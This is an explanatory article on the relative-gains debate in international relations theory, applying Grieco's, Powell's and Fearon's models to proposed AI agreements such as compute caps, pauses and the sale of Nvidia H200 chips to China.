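# Relative gains and international AI agreements: why states resist limiting development or sharing access

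## What AI agreements ask of states, and two ways of counting gains

In international relations, a relative gain is what a state gets from an agreement compared with what a rival gets. Since the 1980s, scholars have disagreed about how often governments reject beneficial agreements because a rival would benefit more. The debate developed around trade and military security, but it now also applies to artificial intelligence, because several proposed agreements would have states limit the AI they develop, let other countries use it, or both.

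In November 2026, the most advanced AI chip that Chinese customers could buy under American licences was the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia. In an example with invented numbers, a year of these sales earns the United States $10 billion, and the chips are worth $30 billion more to China than their price because Chinese companies can build better AI with them. The United States is the leader (the state ahead in a technology) and China is the laggard (the state behind). If both countries gain, why might the leader refuse the sales?

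An official who considers only the American gain has no reason to refuse. But China gains three times as much, and to an official who takes that into account and expects to face China in a crisis some day, $10 billion starts to seem too little to justify the agreement.

By then, the United States was narrowing the real trade and Chinese buyers were leaving much of it unused. The Straits Times, in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, saw few Chinese orders for the H200 and attributed this to China's attempt to build its own chips. Four days before he spoke, the Commerce Department had moved to tighten the limits on advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent's remarks are consistent with several motives on each side, and the invented numbers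 are meant to isolate only one.

### Absolute and relative gains

The $10 billion is the American absolute gain, which is what a state gets from an agreement compared with having no agreement. The relative gain is measured against China's $30 billion instead, which puts the United States $20 billion behind. A state has a relative-gains concern when it is reluctant to accept a beneficial agreement because a rival would benefit more.

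In many ordinary bargains, both sides gain and the price decides who gains more. *After Hegemony* (Keohane 1984), a book on how states cooperate without a dominant power to organise them, uses an invented case to illustrate an argument by the economist Ronald Coase. Soot from a paint factory dirties the washing at a laundry. The laundry could move its drying indoors for $20,000, while the factory could stop the soot for $10,000. If the law lets the factory pollute, the laundry does best to pay the factory some sum between those two. At $11,000 the laundry saves $9,000 and the factory clears $1,000; at $19,000 the gains are reversed. By Coase's reasoning, the soot disappears at any price in the range. The laundry owner has little reason to worry if the factory gains more, because the factory will not turn its profit into military power.

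The laundry can also go to court if the factory takes the money and keeps polluting. A government cheated by another government has no such recourse, because no authority above states can enforce agreements between them. Political scientists call this condition anarchy. The term doesn't imply disorder, since most borders are quiet and there is a great deal of trade. As Keohane points out, Coase's result assumed a legal framework, perfect information and costless bargaining, and world politics has none of them.

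### The prisoner's dilemma

The prisoner's dilemma is game theorists' standard model of how two parties can fail to reach an agreement that both want. In Keohane's version, a prosecutor questions two partners in crime separately. If both keep quiet, each serves thirty days. If both confess, each serves a year. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves five years. Each prisoner gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, so both confess and serve a year instead of thirty days. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this kind in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which was studying game theory for possible uses in nuclear strategy.

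In this version of the game, two states replace the prisoners. Both have promised to stay under a limit on AI training, and each can break the promise in secret. The numbers below are Keohane's, with new labels. Higher numbers are better, and State A's payoff comes first.

| | State B keeps the limit | State B breaks the limit |
|---|---|---|
| **State A keeps the limit** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **State A breaks the limit** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

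If B keeps the limit, A gets 4 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks the limit, A gets 2 by breaking it too and 1 by keeping it. Breaking the limit is therefore a dominant strategy for A, meaning that A does better by breaking it whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both break it and get 2 each, though each would get 3 if both kept it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that each player only has to know its own payoffs, so two governments can reach this worse outcome even if neither wishes the other harm.

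*US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*, a September 2026 opinion piece in The Indian Express, describes AI in similar terms. A company that slows down alone risks giving an advantage to its competitors, and a country that does so risks giving one to other countries.

Prisoners can escape the dilemma if somebody will punish a confession. Keohane imagines that both belong to the Mafia, so whoever confesses can expect to be murdered. Both then keep quiet, even without kindness or trust. Under anarchy, no higher authority enforces agreements between states, so the states have to punish violations themselves.

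### Why repetition helps

Two sides can cooperate if they expect to meet again. Using computer tournaments and mathematical analysis of the repeated game, the political scientist Robert Axelrod found that a simple strategy called tit for tat, which keeps the agreement in the first round and then does whatever the other side did last time, does well in a wide range of settings. As he sums it up in *How to Promote Cooperation*, cooperation based on reciprocity can emerge and stay stable among egoists if the "shadow of the future" is long enough.

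The table's numbers give a length for that shadow. Let *w*, somewhere between 0 and 1, be the weight a state puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's; the year after then counts for *w*², and so on. Suppose State B plays tit for tat. If State A keeps the limit for good, it collects 3 every year, worth 3/(1 − *w*) in total. If A breaks the limit now and goes on breaking it, it collects 4 once and 2 every year after that, worth 4 + 2*w*/(1 − *w*). Keeping the limit pays better whenever *w* is above one half. With *w* at 0.8 the totals are 15 for keeping and 12 for breaking. With *w* at 0.3, for a government that doubts the agreement will last or cares mostly about this year, they are about 4.3 and 4.9, and cheating wins. (Breaking and keeping the limit in alternate years turns out to have the same threshold.)

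Keohane argues that dealings between states often resemble this repeated game more than the single round. Only a few governments matter on a given issue, and they watch each other closely and negotiate more or less continuously. A government can usually also stop cooperating once it finds a partner cheating.

AI may strain that last condition. Tit for tat answers a violation one round late, which works only if the cheated side can still respond effectively when it finds out. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this problem with two countries that pause AI development and pay to monitor each other. Cooperation is sustainable in the model when the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats needs less and less time to reach the frozen frontier, and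 the other has less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation is sustainable through month 18.9. That figure depends on the example's assumptions, but the shrinking response time applies more generally.

### Waltz and Keohane

Kenneth Waltz set out the neorealist view in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). In his account, states perform much the same functions and have no authority above them, so they differ in how capable they are. Since no one else will guarantee their safety, they put security ahead of other goals. Competition then pushes governments with very different politics towards similar conduct, such as building up strength against any state that is becoming too powerful. States do cooperate in this view, but their pursuit of security limits how much. The idea that security matters more than wealth is much older than the theory. Adam Smith, though an advocate of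 free trade, defended a set of British trade restrictions on the ground that "defence is of much more importance than opulence", in a passage that Keohane quotes.

Liberal institutionalists accept some of this. Keohane and Martin, replying to the realist John Mearsheimer, agree that states are rational egoists and that no higher authority can enforce agreements between them, and they expect cooperation only where states have significant interests in common. But they argue that institutions can help states cooperate. Keohane writes of regimes, the principles, rules and procedures around which governments' expectations converge on some issue. A regime cannot force a state to do anything, but it can make negotiation easier, give governments better information about each other, and tie separate issues together. Under the postwar trade rules, for instance, a discriminatory tariff counted as a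 violation of the whole arrangement and justified retaliation, so governments had to weigh the immediate gain from such a tariff against the later response. Some regimes can also keep benefits from outsiders. Only members of the International Energy Agency, for example, have a claim on its emergency oil-sharing scheme.

An egoist, in Keohane's usage, judges an outcome by its own welfare alone, which means it counts absolute gains. Keohane notes that governments may resist mutually beneficial cooperation "if it helps others more than themselves", but his book's main argument concerns governments that do not think this way. The realist Joseph Grieco objected, in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988), that institutionalists had misread how anarchy affects states' willingness to cooperate. The payoff table leaves room for this objection because both states get 3 for keeping the limit,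 so the question of who gains more never arises. In AI it arises quickly, since the parties start from different positions and an agreement can require different things of them.

### Restraint

An AI agreement can require restraint, which means not developing AI beyond an agreed limit. The limit is often on compute, the computing power used to train or run an AI model. Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that chips perform. The usual targets are frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time.

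The most detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The cap would have prohibited DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴. To make the cap verifiable, the draft also bars anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) outside monitored facilities.

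Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that models would keep improving under a compute cap through better training data and algorithms, even if the cap were lower than what developers commonly use. Anyone who wants progress to stop therefore has to restrict research as well. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists the likely targets: work on general-purpose AI capabilities, possibly the design of AI chips, and methods for training a model across many scattered sites, which would make the cap harder to police. Companies could still offer their existing models to customers, so a state would mostly be giving up future AI. That changes if catastrophically dangerous systems already exist when the agreement begins. Inspectors would then have to monitor the running of models as well as their training, according to *The Closing Window*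 (2026).

Restraint also varies in how long it lasts. A pause stops development for a period, after which the parties resume or renegotiate. Finke imagines a cap that rises in steps as agreed conditions are met. A ban forbids some kind of AI, either permanently or until something changes. Scher and colleagues propose a ban on superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can build it safely, which could take decades. The American-Chinese talks of 2026 did not come close to such a ban, but they did produce a channel for handling AI incidents, as reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

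Two states can give up different amounts under the same limit, depending on the capability gap between them. This gap is how far the laggard's best AI systems trail the leader's, usually given in months. In July 2026 Finke put the American lead over China at around seven months. Scher and colleagues list the loss of that lead among the drawbacks of their agreement.

### Sharing access

An agreement can also require a state to share access, which means letting another state use AI models, chips, research results or AI income that the first could withhold. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Clare, Manning and Dennis), a summary of a report from the research organisation GovAI, groups the forms of sharing by what is shared.

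Model access lets people in another country use an AI system that somebody else has built. A company might charge less in poorer countries, or a government might finance its companies' AI exports. The supplier keeps the model on its own computers and can cut off the service. The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes the weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model. The developer cannot take back the copies once people have downloaded them.

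Chips and research results help a recipient build its own AI. Clare and colleagues put subsidised cloud computing, training for engineers, valuable datasets and information about how developers train their models in the same category. They also suggest a shared pool of compute modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory that many states fund jointly. A government that wants technological independence will value this kind of sharing most, but it also spreads the means of making powerful AI furthest.

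Income is the loosest form. AI companies could promise to give away profits above some threshold, or an international fund could buy shares in them and distribute the dividends worldwide. Recipients could spend this income as they liked, but the money would not by itself give them any say in how the technology develops.

An agreement can also combine restraint with sharing. The draft by Scher and colleagues consists almost entirely of restraints, but it also suggests offering other states access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses to encourage them to join.

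## Why a state may refuse a deal that benefits it

A government can reject an AI agreement even when it concludes that the agreement would leave it better off. Grieco's explanation, in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, starts with what states lack under anarchy. Institutionalists stress that states have no court to enforce promises. Realists think states also have no protector, since no police force will come if one state attacks another. Grieco cites the French theorist Raymond Aron, who wrote that international relations take place "within the shadow of war", and the British historian E. H. Carr, who thought war lurked behind international politics much as revolution lurks behind domestic politics.

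This danger exists even between states now on good terms. Grieco takes that premise from Waltz, who argued that cooperation can fail even when neither side has a hostile character or plans, because neither can be sure what the other will want later. The United States and the Soviet Union fought Germany as allies but became rivals within a few years.

If nobody else will protect a state, and any partner might one day turn on it, its safety depends on how strong it is compared with other states. Waltz concluded that insecure states look at a possible joint gain and ask "Who will gain more?" If the gain splits two to one, the state with the larger share could use it to damage or destroy the other. Grieco argues from this that a state will stay out of an agreement, leave it, or sharply limit its commitment if it believes its partners are gaining more, even when its own absolute gain is large.

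A state can worry about relative gains without wanting dominance. Grieco calls all states "defensive positionalists", meaning that they fear others will pull ahead. Other scholars had read realism as a theory of states that compete for rank or try to widen their lead, and Grieco accepts that some states do so. He restated his point in 1993, writing that states are "acutely sensitive to any erosion of their relative capabilities", a line that the Open University quotes in its teaching material. A state that is behind in AI can therefore worry about relative gains just as a leader can.

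The premises give a state a reason to dislike a gap in its partner's favour, but Grieco still needs a number for how much of its own gain the state should give up to avoid one.

### The sensitivity coefficient

Grieco's formula for the value of a deal to a state is

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own payoff, W is its partner's, and k is the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. If U is above zero the state accepts the deal, and if U is below zero it refuses.

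In the hypothetical chip sale, the United States gains $10 billion and China gains $30 billion, so U = 10 − 20k for the United States. An official with k = 0 counts only the American gain, as Keohane's egoist would, and values the sale at 10. The value falls to 6 at k = 0.2 and to zero at k = 0.5. Any official more sensitive to the gap than that refuses the sale.

Grieco expects k to be lowest in what the political scientist Karl Deutsch called a pluralistic security community, a group of independent states with real assurance that they will not fight each other. Deutsch's examples were Canada with the United States and Norway with Sweden. Grieco expects k to rise as a relationship comes closer to war. He also expects it to be higher if the partner is an old adversary, the issue is security, the state's own power is declining, or the partner can easily turn its payoff into capabilities or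 influence. He compares k to a term in Lewis Richardson's mathematical model of arms races, which measures how strongly one state feels it must match another's weapons.

A central dispute between the two schools is how often k is large enough to matter. Keohane confined concern about relative gains to "positional goods" such as status, which one state can gain only at another's expense. The political scientist Charles Lipson expected to find it only in security relationships. Grieco argued in 1988 that k is above zero even between allies, but his 1990 book made an exception for allies who face a clear and immediate threat. By most of his criteria, k should be high between the United States and China over AI, since they are long-standing rivals and treat the technology as a security matter. It is harder to say how readily either could turn an AI gain into power.

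The Dutch scholar Robert Lieshout accepts realist premises but explains states' sensitivity to relative gains differently. In *Neo-institutional realism* (1992), he argues that states are most sensitive when they are nearly equal in power and close to each other, geographically or politically, in a world too unpredictable for them to form stable expectations. A much stronger state can let a weak one grow without feeling threatened, and the weak one will usually avoid a quarrel. As the two approach equality, even a small gain in one's strength starts to look dangerous to the other. If the same holds for AI, an American lead of around seven months over China should make both governments more sensitive than a lead of ten years would.

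Lieshout writes the trade-off as a weighted average, with weight λ on the state's own payoff and 1 − λ on the difference between the two states' payoffs. This is equivalent to Grieco's formula with k = (1 − λ)/λ, so a state that gives the two terms equal weight has k = 1. Lieshout also lets λ change with experience. Once states have specialised within a successful arrangement and invested heavily in it, they care more about their own payoff and less about the gap. In this account, institutions can therefore lower k, but only after cooperation has begun.

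### Problems with the formula

Lieshout found that the formula and Grieco's verbal rule can disagree. In his example, a state expects 25 from a deal and its partner expects 60. Under the rule, the state refuses because its partner gains more. But with k at 0.7,

U = 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5

and the state accepts. The break-even value of k is 25/35, or about 0.71, and only above it does the state refuse. Grieco introduced k to show how gaps make cooperation harder, yet small values of k make it easier than his own rule does.

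The disagreement is sharpest when the gap is small. If the partner expected 26 instead of 60, the rule would still have the state refuse, while under the formula it would refuse only if k were above 25. A little algebra shows why. The formula has a state accept whenever its payoff is more than k/(1 + k) of its partner's. At k = 1 it insists on more than half as much as its partner gets, and at k = 3 on more than three quarters. It would insist on full parity, as the verbal rule requires, only if k were infinite. (Grieco's 1990 book has states object when gaps "substantially" favour their partners, which fits the formula better.)

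Lieshout's more important objection is that Grieco's rule compares the state with its partner, when the decision depends on comparing the deal with no deal. A state may hate that an ally will gain far more from an alliance than it will, but join anyway because a common enemy would otherwise destroy it. A state may also refuse a deal that favours it because it prefers its present position.

This matters for technology because a rival that cannot buy something may make it. For an American official with k = 1, the chip sale is worth 10 − 20 = −10. If refusing the sale leaves both countries with nothing, refusal is worth zero and the official is right to refuse. But suppose Chinese companies could get $25 billion of the benefit by using Chinese chips instead. Refusal then leaves the United States with nothing and China with 25, which is worth −25 to this official, so the sale is better at −10.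 At this value of k, refusing makes sense only if China's alternative is worth less than $10 billion to it. Two officials who fear China equally could therefore disagree about the sale because they disagree about how much Chinese companies could gain from Chinese chips.

The formula also fits poorly with Grieco's view that states are defensive, because a gap in the state's favour raises U by as much as an equal gap against it lowers U. With k at 1, a state would prefer a deal worth 10 to itself and nothing to its partner (U = 20) to a deal worth 15 to each (U = 15). A state with that preference is trying to widen its lead. A defensive version would count the gap only when the partner gains more.

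A very large k creates another difficulty. The political scientist James Fearon pointed out, in a note to a 2018 article on the costs of anarchy, that anarchy causes no shared loss in a purely zero-sum world. If each state cared only about the gap, the deal would be worth V − W to one and W − V to the other. Those values always add up to zero, so no outcome could be better for both states, even under a world government with unlimited powers of enforcement. The realist claim that anarchy makes states miss mutually beneficial deals can therefore hold only if states still care about their own payoffs.

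*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a post on the political science site svmiller.com, goes further and calls the whole debate misconceived. When two states divide a fixed good such as territory, every share is relative, because one side can get more only if the other gets less. Its example is the 1993 agreement in which China and India reaffirmed the status quo on their disputed border. India got less than it wanted, and any goodwill that followed did not change the division. This argument holds for a border but applies less well to the chip sale, which creates $40 billion of benefit that would not otherwise exist. The countries produce that sum together, even though they compete over how to split it.

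The post also objects that Grieco assumes that states care about relative gains, when he should explain what determines how much they care. This objection is harder to answer. The post draws on Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, which traces the concern to the conditions that states face instead of building it into their preferences. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal's *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco calls Powell's model constructive but says that it leaves out other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains.

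### Fear of cheating

Governments rarely say how much weight they give to relative gains (k). They say that an agreement threatens national security, which can refer to quite different worries. The worry institutionalists have studied most is fear of cheating, where a government likes the agreement as written but expects its partner to break it. One way to identify this fear is to ask whether perfect verification would remove the objection. In Lieshout's example it would not, because even when both states keep every promise, the partner receives 60 and the state only 25, so a state with k = 1 still refuses.

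American and Soviet arms control came close to testing this. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) recounts that the Soviet Union rejected on-site inspections in the 1950s, and that the Truman and Eisenhower administrations argued that arms control without them was unenforceable and dangerous. In the early 1960s, reconnaissance satellites made it possible to check some limits from space, which removed much of the stated obstacle to an agreement.

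Serious negotiation did follow, which suggests that the fear of cheating was partly real. The SALT I talks produced limits on missile defences and new offensive missiles, and the 1972 treaty relied on satellites for monitoring. But the main obstacles in those talks were the number and placement of missile defences, which missiles would count, and who would give way. Fearon adds that the American military's objections to SALT I over monitoring were often an acceptable cover for disliking the terms. Similarly, the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, whose study Fearon uses, found that most American officials in the 1950s doubted that verification would work but believed in any case that an arms build-up would serve the country better.

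Verification can also create a relative gain by giving inspectors a chance to spy. Soviet leaders did not trust American assurances that inspectors would not do so. Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that nobody can stop a mouse in a room from going for the cheese. A state that rejects inspectors may therefore intend to cheat, or it may fear what they will learn. The test works only if the imagined verification is perfect and reveals nothing except compliance. An inspector who had to examine an AI company's training methods would learn more than that.

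### Bargaining over the split

Two governments can trust each other to comply and still fail to agree because each is holding out for better terms. Almost any treaty can take many forms, so states have to settle on one before there is anything to enforce. Fearon thinks scholars have often mistaken this bargaining problem for a relative-gains problem.

His model combines the two stages. Two states first bargain over two possible agreements, and each prefers a different one. Both lose something every year they go without a deal, and the first to give in accepts the agreement the other prefers. They then carry out the agreement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which either can cheat and the other takes time to notice.

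Both stages depend on the discount rate *r*, the yearly rate at which states mark down future payoffs. A low *r* means a long shadow of the future. If the bargaining does not end at once, the expected wait for an agreement in the model is

T = (x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)])

where x and y are the yearly values of the two agreements to one of the states, and c₁ and c₂ are the yearly costs to each state of having no deal. Fearon gives an example with x = 1, y = 0, both costs at 5 and *r* at 10 per cent. The expected wait is then 1/(0.10 × 10), or one year, and the states agree within a year about 63 per cent of the time. With *r* at 2 per cent, the expected wait rises to five years, and the chance of agreement in the first year falls to about 18 per cent.

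More patient states gain more by holding out for better terms, because those terms last as long as the agreement does. An extra 1 every year is worth 10 in total when *r* is 10 per cent and 50 when *r* is 2 per cent, while the loss from holding out for another year is the same in both cases.

A lower *r* makes an agreement easier to enforce. In the model, an agreement holds as long as *r* multiplied by the time needed to detect cheating stays below a ceiling set by the payoffs. Cutting *r* from 10 to 2 per cent therefore lets the agreement survive a detection delay five times as long. The same cut also makes the expected wait for the agreement five times as long, because a longer future gives each side more reason to fight over the terms.

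The exact figures depend on there being only two possible agreements. In standard bargaining models, states agree at once if they can propose any compromise and know each other's position. Long delays can return when each state is unsure how badly the other needs a deal, because a state can then hold out to show that it can do without one. Fearon interprets the early Cold War this way. In a 1955 memo, the American secretary of state John Foster Dulles argued that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the resulting bargaining power for little in return. The arms race was costly, but Dulles expected the Soviet Union to give way first.

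Similarly, in the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, governments made the key concessions only when the American negotiators' authority from Congress was about to expire. The negotiators could no longer wait for a better offer, though neither verification nor the balance of power had changed that month. By the same logic, governments should bargain harder over an AI ban that may last for decades than over a one-year pause, even if the ban were just as easy to enforce.

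Asking whether a state would still object under a different split can help distinguish bargaining from a relative-gains concern, but a better split can satisfy both kinds of state. A state that is bargaining wants more for itself and gains nothing if its partner merely gets less, while a state with a relative-gains concern does gain from that. In Lieshout's example with k at 1, cutting the partner's payoff from 60 to 40 while leaving the state's own at 25 raises the value of the deal from −10 to 10, so the state accepts even though its own payoff has not improved.

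Fearon sets a stricter standard for what he calls a relative-gains problem. It exists only if at least one state would refuse every possible division of the benefits because it fears that its partner will later use its added strength for military threats or economic extortion. This requires both that the partner cannot credibly promise to leave its new strength unused and that the states cannot find a division that preserves their relative bargaining power. Tit for tat doesn't help, because the state that falls behind may no longer be able to retaliate effectively.

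Grieco's formula alone cannot produce a problem of that kind. If the two states gain equally, W − V is zero and the deal is worth V to each, however high k is. Any benefit that states can divide evenly should therefore lead to a deal. Fearon objects that realists have not explained what would stop states from finding such a division. Grieco replied that states sometimes do receive unequal gains in practice, and that it is implausible to expect them to routinely bargain the difference away.

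States do sometimes compensate a partner that would otherwise gain less. *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* cites the negotiations of 1968–70 over Nordek, a proposed Nordic economic union. Sweden offered most of the money for a development bank that would largely support Norwegian industry, which helped to attract Norway. But money can only even out a gap if the disadvantaged state regards it as a substitute for what its partner is getting. That is plausible for a factory loan, but a state that expects its partner to gain a military advantage may not accept any sum. Its objection then meets Fearon's standard as well as Grieco's.

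### Domestic interests

The formulas treat a state as a single decision-maker. But governments contain ministries and armed services that want to protect their budgets, and they hear from companies that would lose money under an agreement. Each of these groups has an incentive to describe its own loss as a danger to the nation. The test for this explanation is whether the government would still object if the group had no influence or were fully compensated for its loss.

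Evangelista relies heavily on this explanation in his account of the 1950s. He argues that Eisenhower and Dulles regarded the arms race as costly, but that the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the American armed services) did not, because of their institutional interests, and that the chiefs could block concessions. Fearon is less sure, because the chiefs have no formal veto over a president, though their testimony to Congress can sometimes amount to one. If Eisenhower could have overruled them and chose to hold out anyway, removing their opposition would have changed little.

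Concern for a country's high-technology companies is especially easy to mistake for concern about relative gains. An official may fear that an agreement will help foreign competitors in an industry where the largest producer has the lowest costs, so that the home companies never catch up. That official is comparing national performance and may well speak of relative gains. By Fearon's standard, however, the worry is about relative gains only if the official expects the foreign government to use its advantage for coercion. Otherwise the official is worried about the country's own future income, which is an absolute gain. Fearon makes this criticism of Grieco's evidence from trade negotiations, among others.

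Commercial and security motives are harder to separate in practice than in theory. A chipmaker's profits may pay for research that the armed forces later need, so the same policy would protect both the company and the country. Without the industry's lobbying, the state would object to a deal less strongly but would still object, and an outside observer would struggle to tell how much of the original objection was based on security.

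### Applying the tests to the chip sale

An American official who opposes selling H200 chips to China could have any of these motives. Suppose the sale requires buyers to use the chips only for civilian work, and assume the same invented gains of $10 billion and $30 billion. The table shows how four officials, each with a single motive, would respond to four changes in the proposal. The official concerned with relative gains has k = 1.

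| Motive for opposing the sale | Perfect verification of civilian use | Higher price: each country gains $20 billion | Weaker chip: the US gains $10 billion, China $12 billion | The lobby loses its influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of cheating | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Bargaining for a better price | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| Pressure from American AI companies that compete with Chinese ones | Refuses | Refuses | May accept | Accepts |
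| Relative-gains concern | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts | Refuses |

The two officials respond differently to the weaker chip. The one who is bargaining has no reason to change position, because the chip brings no extra revenue. For the official concerned about relative gains, it raises the value of the sale from −10 to 8 by removing most of China's gain. A policy of selling a second-tier chip and withholding the best ones looks like this kind of adjustment, although American AI companies that compete with Chinese developers might also favour it.

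The higher price is a less certain solution than the table suggests, because it makes the two gains equal only in dollars. The United States would hold cash, while China would hold computing power. An official who thinks computing power will matter more in a crisis would still see a gap, and might refuse at any price. That refusal would be a relative-gains problem in Fearon's strict sense. Perfect verification has a similar limit, since an official may believe that civilian AI makes China stronger even if its armed forces never use the chips.

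China's side of the trade is harder to explain. With the same invented numbers, the gap is in China's favour, so the sale is worth 30 + 20k to China, and a Chinese official should accept it at any value of k. Yet there were few real orders. Lieshout's objection about the status quo may explain why, since a state can turn down a deal that favours it if it prefers its position without the deal. If buying American chips now would slow the growth of China's chip industry, China's gain from the sale could be far below $30 billion, or even negative.

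The other motives are also possible here. Chinese buyers might fear that Washington will cut off supplies once their systems depend on American chips, and the latest tightening of US limits is unlikely to have reassured them. A binding guarantee of supply would remove that objection. If Beijing is refusing in order to get a more advanced chip, orders should rise when Washington offers one. If Chinese chipmakers want the home market for themselves, they would press for refusal even if supply were secure and the chip were better. China's effort to build its own chips is consistent with both a government that fears American leverage and an industry that wants customers.

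## When a rival's gain becomes a danger

Grieco's formula takes k, a state's sensitivity to gaps, as given. In 1991 Powell offered an explanation for this sensitivity that assumes states want only absolute gains. Such states may still reject a deal that gives a partner more, because the partner could later use its extra strength to take something from them.

*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* explains that economists similarly assume a firm wants as much profit as possible, whether it is a monopolist or one of many competitors. The lack of competition explains why a monopolist charges more, without assuming that it is greedier. Realists and institutionalists had instead used much the same prisoner's dilemma but made different assumptions about what states want, and evidence could not settle which assumption was right. Powell kept states' goals fixed and changed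 the constraints they face, above all the cost of using force.

### Powell's model

The model has two states and two periods. In the first, the states settle their economic relations, and what each earns helps determine how strong it will be. In the second, they can keep dealing with each other, or one can attack, and fighting is costly.

A state deciding whether to cooperate in the first period has to work out what would happen in the second. If even the stronger side would lose more than it gained by fighting, neither state will attack, and a slight advantage in strength makes no difference. In this case, which is the one institutionalists describe, each state can accept any deal that benefits it, and the remaining danger is ordinary cheating.

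Now suppose a state would lose little by fighting compared with what it could win. A partner that has pulled ahead then has a reason to attack or to threaten to. The other state expects its partner's gain in the first period to cause it a loss in the second, and it refuses the deal if that loss is larger than its own gain. To an observer, the government would seem to give up a gain because its rival would gain more, as realists predict. Many of the differences between the two schools therefore appear as special cases of Powell's model.

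### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and a simpler set-up than Powell's. States A and B each have a power of 50. A deal would raise A's wealth and power by 10 each, and B's by 20 each. Later the two states will divide a prize worth S, such as a disputed stretch of sea, in proportion to their power.

Without the deal, A has half the power and gets half the prize. With the deal, A has 60 out of 130, so its share falls to about 46.2 per cent. The drop is 1/2 − 60/130, which is 1/26, so the deal changes A's total by

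10 − S/26

This is above zero when S is less than 260, so A accepts. When S is more than 260, A refuses. If the prize is worth 130, A loses 5 of it and still comes out 5 ahead. If the prize is worth 520, A loses 20 and ends up 10 worse off. A's preferences and B's gain from the deal are the same in both cases, so A's answer changes because A has more to lose later.

Grieco's formula can also describe A's decisions. It values this deal at 10 − 10k, which equals 10 − S/26 when k is S/260. A therefore acts like a state with a k of 0.5 when the prize is 130, and a k of 2 when it is 520. An observer who saw only these decisions might conclude that A had come to resent B's success, even though A cared about it only as a threat to its own share.

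The size of B's lead also matters. If B gained 12 from the deal instead of 20, A would accept it as long as the prize was below 1,220. If B gained 30, A would refuse if the prize was above 140.

So far B has been able to claim its larger share without fighting. Suppose instead that the states currently split a prize worth 520 evenly, and that B would have to fight to change the split. Suppose also that A, to avoid a war, gives up exactly as much as B could expect to win by fighting, minus what B would lose in the war.

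| Cost of fighting to B | What A gives up | A's overall result from the deal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | −10 |
| 5 | 15 | −5 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 15 | 5 | +5 |
| 20 or more | 0 | +10 |

If B's losses from fighting would exceed 10, A should take the deal, even though B still gains twice as much. At 20 or more, B cannot credibly threaten to fight, so A can ignore the gap. No war occurs in any row, but A loses because B could fight, so a long peace between two states does not prove that relative gains are harmless to them.

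### Conversion

Conversion means turning an advantage gained under an agreement into military or bargaining power over the partner. The example assumed complete conversion, with each unit of wealth also becoming a unit of power. If only half of each side's new wealth became power, A would have 55 and B would have 60, and A would accept the agreement if the prize were worth less than 460. If a tenth became power, that limit would rise to 2,060. If none did, A would accept the agreement however much the prize was worth.

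The two sides may also convert their gains into power at different rates. Suppose a deal brings A and B 10 each, but only B's gain turns fully into power, while A's adds none. A then has 50 out of a total power of 110, and should refuse the deal if the prize is above 220. That threshold is lower than the original 260, even though both sides now gain the same wealth. An agreement that looks balanced in dollars can therefore be more dangerous than one that gives the partner twice as much. Raising the price of the H200 chips has this problem. How readily an advantage in AI converts into power depends on what armed forces and economies can do with it.

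### Why a promise is not enough

When the prize is worth 520 and using force costs nothing, the deal leaves A 10 worse off and B 40 better off, with B getting 20 in new wealth and 20 more of the prize. Together the two states gain 30, so there ought to be terms that suit both.

B could promise to keep splitting the prize evenly. But B will be stronger after the deal, and breaking the promise will be worth 20 to it. A can foresee this, and no authority will hold B to its word. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because both sides know that one will later have reason to break its promise.

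Fearon argues that the relative-gains problem is really a commitment problem. It is therefore the same kind of problem as the cheating that institutionalists study, but tit for tat cannot solve it once the deal has weakened one side. Fearon sees a similar problem when factions in a civil war negotiate a constitution. The faction that ends up in power may be able to eliminate its opponents or permanently weaken them, leaving them unable to punish a violation.

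B could also pay A in advance. If the payment moves power as well as wealth, it can be small. Each unit that B hands over raises A's share of the prize by 1/130, which is worth 4 when the prize is 520. Counting the unit itself, A gains 5, so a payment of just over 2 outweighs its loss of 10. If B pays in money that A cannot turn into power, and the payment leaves B's power unchanged, A needs more than 10. B can afford that out of the 20 it earns from the deal.

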